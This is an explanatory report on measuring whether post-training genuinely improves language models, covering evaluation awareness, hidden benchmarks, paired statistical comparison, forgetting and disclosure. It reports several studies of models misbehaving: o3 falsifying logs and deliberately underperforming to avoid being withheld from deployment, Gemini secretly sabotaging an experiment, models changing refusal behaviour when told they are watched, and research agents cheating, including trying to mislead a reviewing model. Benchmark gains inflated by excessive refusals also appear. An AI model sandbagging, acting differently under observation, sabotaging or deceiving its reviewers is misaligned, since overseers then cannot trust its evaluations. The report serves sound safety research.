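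| After RL | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Both studies found that awareness rose during SFT and again during RL, but in this study it fell after DPO only in the smaller model. The judge rated nearly all the signs of awareness in the post-trained models as weak or ambiguous, so these figures reflect passing suspicion more than confident recognition.

The kind of test the model suspects also matters. Some of the flagged Olmo responses raise the possibility that the user is testing the AI's boundaries, which is reasonable when someone is attempting a jailbreak. Another commenter on the Olmo post considers this less worrying than a model that behaves well because it suspects an alignment audit. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspicion of a capability test from suspicion of a safety test. Both were associated with more refusals than no suspicion, but to different extents, so an overall awareness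 rate can stay the same while the rate of safety-relevant suspicion changes.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't can mislead, because blatantly harmful requests are more likely both to look like tests and to be refused. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses to the same question, using questions that had produced both kinds. The extra refusals linked to test awareness seemed to grow during RL, but they varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain. The pattern during SFT was even less clear.

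Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence about cause. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), an Apollo Research and OpenAI study of training meant to stop models from scheming, inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning. This changed how often the model took covert actions, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same summary cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

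*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models tested. However, a model may read such a note as a request to be careful, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

The change is sometimes towards less caution. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an exploratory study, told models that safety researchers would review their responses. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a large Qwen3 model became 22 points more likely to refuse them. In the simulated AI company of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These are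 too few runs to show a difference.

The tests from the Apollo and OpenAI study show how awareness and misbehaviour can change during safety training. OpenAI compared o3 late in its capability training with the released model, which had also had safety training. It measured "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario does not mention. This is broader than suspecting an alignment test.

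| Test | Measure | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying a log | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Safety training seems to have worked extremely well on the log test, but OpenAI points out that the results do not show whether the model learned good behaviour for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the other test, the model had a reason to answer badly, because a high score on a set of questions would stop its deployment. Both measures rose in that test, so more thought about oversight did not bring better behaviour. OpenAI chose this test as a rare case, so the 10.8% does not describe o3's behaviour in general.

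Both routes to a good score are most plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, and that it mentioned being tested 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Training on artificial dilemmas may have taught it what such tests look like, though other parts of its training could also explain the rise. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to recognising tests. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore accounted for part of its good results, but there is no sign that it accounted for all of its improvement.

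### Awareness that the model does not state

Most of these studies count how often a model writes that it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues looked for recognition in the internal activations of six open-weight models. They found a direction that separated honesty-test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. However, a prompt's position along this direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The honesty prompts also differed from the ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the direction may reflect those differences rather than recognition, as can happen in a badly matched membership test.

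Internal measurements have also shown possible test awareness in audits where the model never mentioned being tested. *AI safety at the frontier* describes a tool that Anthropic used to translate Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text. The tool flagged awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. But it also flagged about 4% of ordinary conversations, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of test awareness.

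Removing the statements does not necessarily remove the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write Python code with more type annotations when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The model still used annotations 7 points more often in test-like tasks, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. The researchers trained this difference in deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But a developer can't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness just because the model's reasoning never mentions a test.

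## Independent evidence for a post-training claim

Because no single test rules out every reason that a post-training score might overstate the real improvement, a developer can change one part of the original measurement at a time, starting with the easiest: the questions, then the kind of question, then the grader, and finally the people who run the test. In the invented example, the first three changes lowered the gain from 30 points to 5. The fourth change guards against developer choices that favour the model.

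### Four checks, their costs and their gaps

| Change | Explanation it rules out | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | The model stored particular training examples | A small share of the data and a search for near-copies | Answers remembered from pretraining, and skills that work only on this kind of question |
| Questions from a different source | The gain extends only to one subject, format or style | Finding or writing the questions and checking that they measure the right thing | Situations that nobody thought to include |
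| A different grader | The model exploits the training evaluator's errors | A stronger judge or paid experts | Errors that both graders share |
| Testers outside the training team | The team chose tests, settings or versions that favoured the model | Access to the model, confidentiality agreements and time before release | Anything the testers cannot see or have no time to try |

A later check does not replace an earlier one. Outside experts grading answers to the training prompts would catch the judge's errors but still count memorised answers as improvement. Outside testers using a public benchmark and its usual judge might reproduce the developer's figure exactly, including its errors.

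The most demanding test makes all four changes at once and comes closest to what users will experience. But if the gain disappears, the developer can't tell which change was responsible, so the separate steps are still useful for deciding what to fix. Random-reward runs and the Oracle Performance Gap can also help explain where a gain came from, though neither shows whether users will benefit from it.

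### An alignment study with a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) combined several of these checks. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the post-training, working on ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Overfitting to the benchmarks was a serious risk because the agents made so many attempts.

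For each fault, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the names of the benchmarks and the starting scores but did not see the test questions. The researchers converted each score into a "closed fraction", the share of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score that training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On one hallucination benchmark, the starting model scored 0.577, so a new score of about 0.79 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Measuring improvement as a share of this gap puts benchmarks with different starting scores on one scale, but it magnifies noise when the starting score is high. From a start of 0.9, a change of one percentage point is a tenth of the gap. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the starting model scored below 0.9.

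The agents' overall score was the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of only 0.42, while a method that closes 0.6 on each has 0.6 for both. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score gets zero, so an agent could not make up for failing on one benchmark by excelling on another.

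The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents. It had to meet two criteria:

- It tests the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks.
- Its questions come from a different domain or use new scenarios.

For deception, the agents optimised three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The hidden benchmark, DeceptionBench, gives models other incentives to deceive. Lying because someone instructs the model to involves a different mechanism, and a remedy for one may not work on the other. The first criterion therefore makes a poor hidden score easier to interpret, but a good score would show that the model lies less under pressure and would be little evidence about other kinds of deception.

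The second criterion was weak for some faults. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden questions came from unseen parts of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising for, so a method could do well on them by learning something specific to that benchmark.

### How the hidden benchmark became a validation set

After the search, Chen and colleagues took the top three methods for each fault and chose the one with the highest hidden score for further testing. This favours methods that scored well by luck, so the hidden benchmark was no longer a clean test of the chosen method. The bias is modest with only three candidates. The study's benchmarks average about 200 questions, so at 50% accuracy the best of three equally good methods would score up to about 3 points too high.

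The paper therefore treats the hidden benchmark as a validation set, meaning data for choosing between versions, and uses Petri for the final test. In Petri, one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used these scores to choose a method in the main experiments. Petri differed from the hidden benchmark in both the kind of question and the grader, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the research team included Anthropic staff. A test by an outside group with a different judge would have been more independent.

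One result on the hidden benchmark did not depend on this selection. For each of the ten faults, the method that ranked first on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The agents never received hidden scores, so they could not have adapted to them.

On Petri, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, which makes it less likely that they relied on a peculiarity of one model.

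For two faults, the researchers audited methods from across the ranking. The table gives average Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A mid-ranked method achieved almost all of the improvement. Methods ranked above it had higher benchmark scores but nearly the same audit scores. The lowest-ranked deception method improved on every benchmark the agents optimised but made the model behave worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two faults are too few to show whether the returns level off, and suggest that such small models may have little room to become safer. The result still gives developers a reason not to assume that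 the last few points on an optimised benchmark will carry over.

### Optimising a single benchmark

When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the methods they found generalised much less well. On prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for. On two other benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark, but each winning method changed the average score on the other benchmarks by no more than 3 points.

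Methods could easily score well by refusing more requests. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Some of the methods that failed left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. A later search on a 32-billion-parameter model optimised ten kinds of safety behaviour together. Its highest score was 48.0, but the best method that passed the refusal check scored 21.6, so a developer who had not measured refusals could have reported more than twice the gain.

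That later search optimised the Petri score, as did an experiment in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had tried more than 50 solutions against Petri, so a new test would be needed to confirm the 65%.

Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some cases overlapped. Only one excluded attempt reached the top three for its fault, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported method. The 2.4% includes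 only the cheating that the monitors detected. Because the benchmarks are public, an agent could imitate their format without seeing the test questions, and the monitors may have missed some subtler imitations.

### Paired comparison with the starting model

A developer can learn more from a test by giving the same items to the model before and after training and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, the trained model gets 90 right that the starting model got wrong, and 60 wrong that the starting model got right. The net gain is 30 items, or 3 percentage points.

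If training had made no difference, an item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test compares the difference between the two counts with the spread expected from chance:

z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. If accuracy rose from 60% to 63%, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a z of only about 1.4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these question-level differences with their standard errors.

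The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but ten questions about the same document are not, and neither are ten answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that allowing for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error. If that happened here, z would fall to 0.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a simple safeguard, running the same comparison on two samples from one model, where any apparent gain must be noise.

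Paired comparison would also have made the capability checks in the automated-researcher study more sensitive. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the starting model's, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. With the reported method, instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

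If a 10-point drop on the 200 instruction-following prompts came from 30 newly failed prompts and 10 newly passed ones, McNemar's test would give a z of −3.2, which would be strong evidence of a real loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out only a collapse in capability. Their claim to have "largely" preserved capability is therefore weaker for instruction following than for the other two skills.

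### Losses hidden by an average

A small change in average score can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted newly right and newly wrong answers for almost 30 pairs of models. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B got 11.4% of items newly right and 10.8% newly wrong, so its average accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%. All these figures are corrected for lucky guesses.

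The average can also rise while the model gets much worse at some tasks. Instruction tuning raised the corrected average of Qwen2.5 14B from 69.7% to 71.3%. But in the group of tests labelled "knowledge", 23.4% of answers became wrong and only 5.1% became right. That group includes counting and reading-comprehension questions, so the model did not necessarily lose factual knowledge.

The correction is needed because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Let A be the accuracy before training, B the accuracy afterwards and k the number of options. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of items that become wrong by chance is

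(1 − A) / (k − 1) × (1 − B)

The first part estimates how many answers were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of answers that were wrong after training. If the 1,000 items in the earlier example had four options each, and accuracy rose from 60% to 63%, the formula would give about 49 of the 60 losses and 49 of the 90 gains as the result of guessing. The corrected counts are 11 losses and 41 gains, so the net gain is still 30.

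This correction may remove too much, because it assumes that guesses before and after training are unrelated, and a model may keep making the same guess. Harmon and colleagues checked it against a count that included only answers on which repeated runs agreed, and found similar patterns. They also found that only 1.3% of answers became wrong and 1.4% became right in Intellect-2, a model that seems to have changed little during RL. This suggests that noise is not the main cause of the larger losses.

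A model may still know the answer to a question that it started getting wrong after post-training. Some coding models put correct answers inside programs, where the grading software failed to find them. Also, only the pretrained models, not the instruction-tuned ones, received worked examples in the prompt, so part of the change may come from the prompts. Developers should therefore read a sample of the newly wrong answers before deciding what training has damaged.

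### What a claim should disclose

Readers can't judge a reported gain without knowing how the developer trained, selected and tested the model. A claim of success should state:

- the sources of the data used at each stage of post-training, and whether any of it resembles the tests, as the scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* did;
- the evaluators that guided training and those that graded the final test;
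- how many versions the developer tried, and which scores it used to choose between them;
- how the developer searched for test questions in the training data, and whether the search could find reworded ones;
- the number of test items and runs, with an interval for the difference between the two models;
- what got worse, including newly wrong answers and refusals of harmless requests.

In an invented example, a company claims that RL raised its tax assistant's accuracy from 52% to 70%. The company trained the model on 8,000 questions from a tax forum and tested it on 400 others from the same forum. The same language-model judge graded both sets. The company tested 40 checkpoints and released the one with the best test score. It removed training questions that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. It published no confidence interval and no information about what got worse.

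The separate test questions make simple memorisation of the training prompts less likely. But forum users often ask the same question in different words, and the search would miss these rewordings. The judge may also have marked wrong answers as correct, and picking the best of 40 checkpoints could have added up to about 5 points by luck. So the evidence supports the claim that the judge accepts more of the model's answers to forum questions after post-training, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

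Suppose an outside accounting firm collects 500 questions that its clients asked after training had ended. Its accountants grade answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which. The post-trained model correctly answers 85 questions that the earlier model got wrong, but misses 50 that the earlier model got right. This is a net gain of 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 11.5. Filing deadlines account for 30 of the 50 new errors but only six of the 85 new correct answers.

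The company could then say that accountants accepted about 7 percentage points more of the answers to real client questions, but that the model had become worse at deadlines. The claim would still apply only to questions like those this firm's clients ask. Grading all 1,000 answers at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours and cost about $25,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid human researchers for their study.

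### Objections to private and new tests

Keeping questions private protects them from contamination but stops outsiders from checking whether they are fair. If a developer writes, runs and grades its own secret test, readers must largely trust its reported result. An independent organisation could hold the questions instead. Before training begins, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After retiring the test, the developer can release the questions so that outsiders can confirm they are unchanged.

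A hash of the test questions proves only that they haven't changed, not that they were good questions or that the developer reported every test it ran. Private questions can also leak. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outside testers have to send their questions there, so they need a supply of replacement questions and an agreement that the developer won't train on the ones they send.

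New tests have faults too, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Pro, and fewer people have had time to look for them. Checking a small sample of questions can miss them. Chen and colleagues looked at about 25 questions from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions were faulty, a random sample of 25 would have a 7% chance of containing no faulty questions.

Faulty questions can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one. If 30% of the questions are impossible to pass, a 10-point gain on the rest will appear as a 7-point gain overall. Tests that accept bad answers are more worrying, because training may have taught the model to produce those answers.

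A paired comparison makes it easier to look for such faults, because only the items on which the two models' scores differ affect the measured gain. In the example with 1,000 items, reviewers could check just the 150 that changed. They shouldn't know which model gave which answer, or they might look harder for faults in the results they dislike. This check would miss any improvements on the other 850 items that the test failed to detect.

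### Current practice and outside evaluators

Developers disclose parts of this evidence, but rarely all of it for one model. AI2 publishes its training data and checkpoints, Anthropic has checked a model's scores for memorised answers, and OpenAI has audited benchmarks it had recommended. However, outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's searches of its training data, and Lambert points out that readers don't know which public benchmarks a laboratory kept out of development.

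Outside researchers already do some testing; UK AISI, for example, has worked with Anthropic on simulated workplaces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

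How useful these evaluators are will depend on what they can see and publish. If they can access only the finished model, they can test it with new questions and a new grader, but they can't count the discarded versions or search the training data. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, only the teams with access to the training data succeeded. Evaluators inside a company could have that access, but they would depend on the company for it, so they need the right to publish unfavourable results without its approval.
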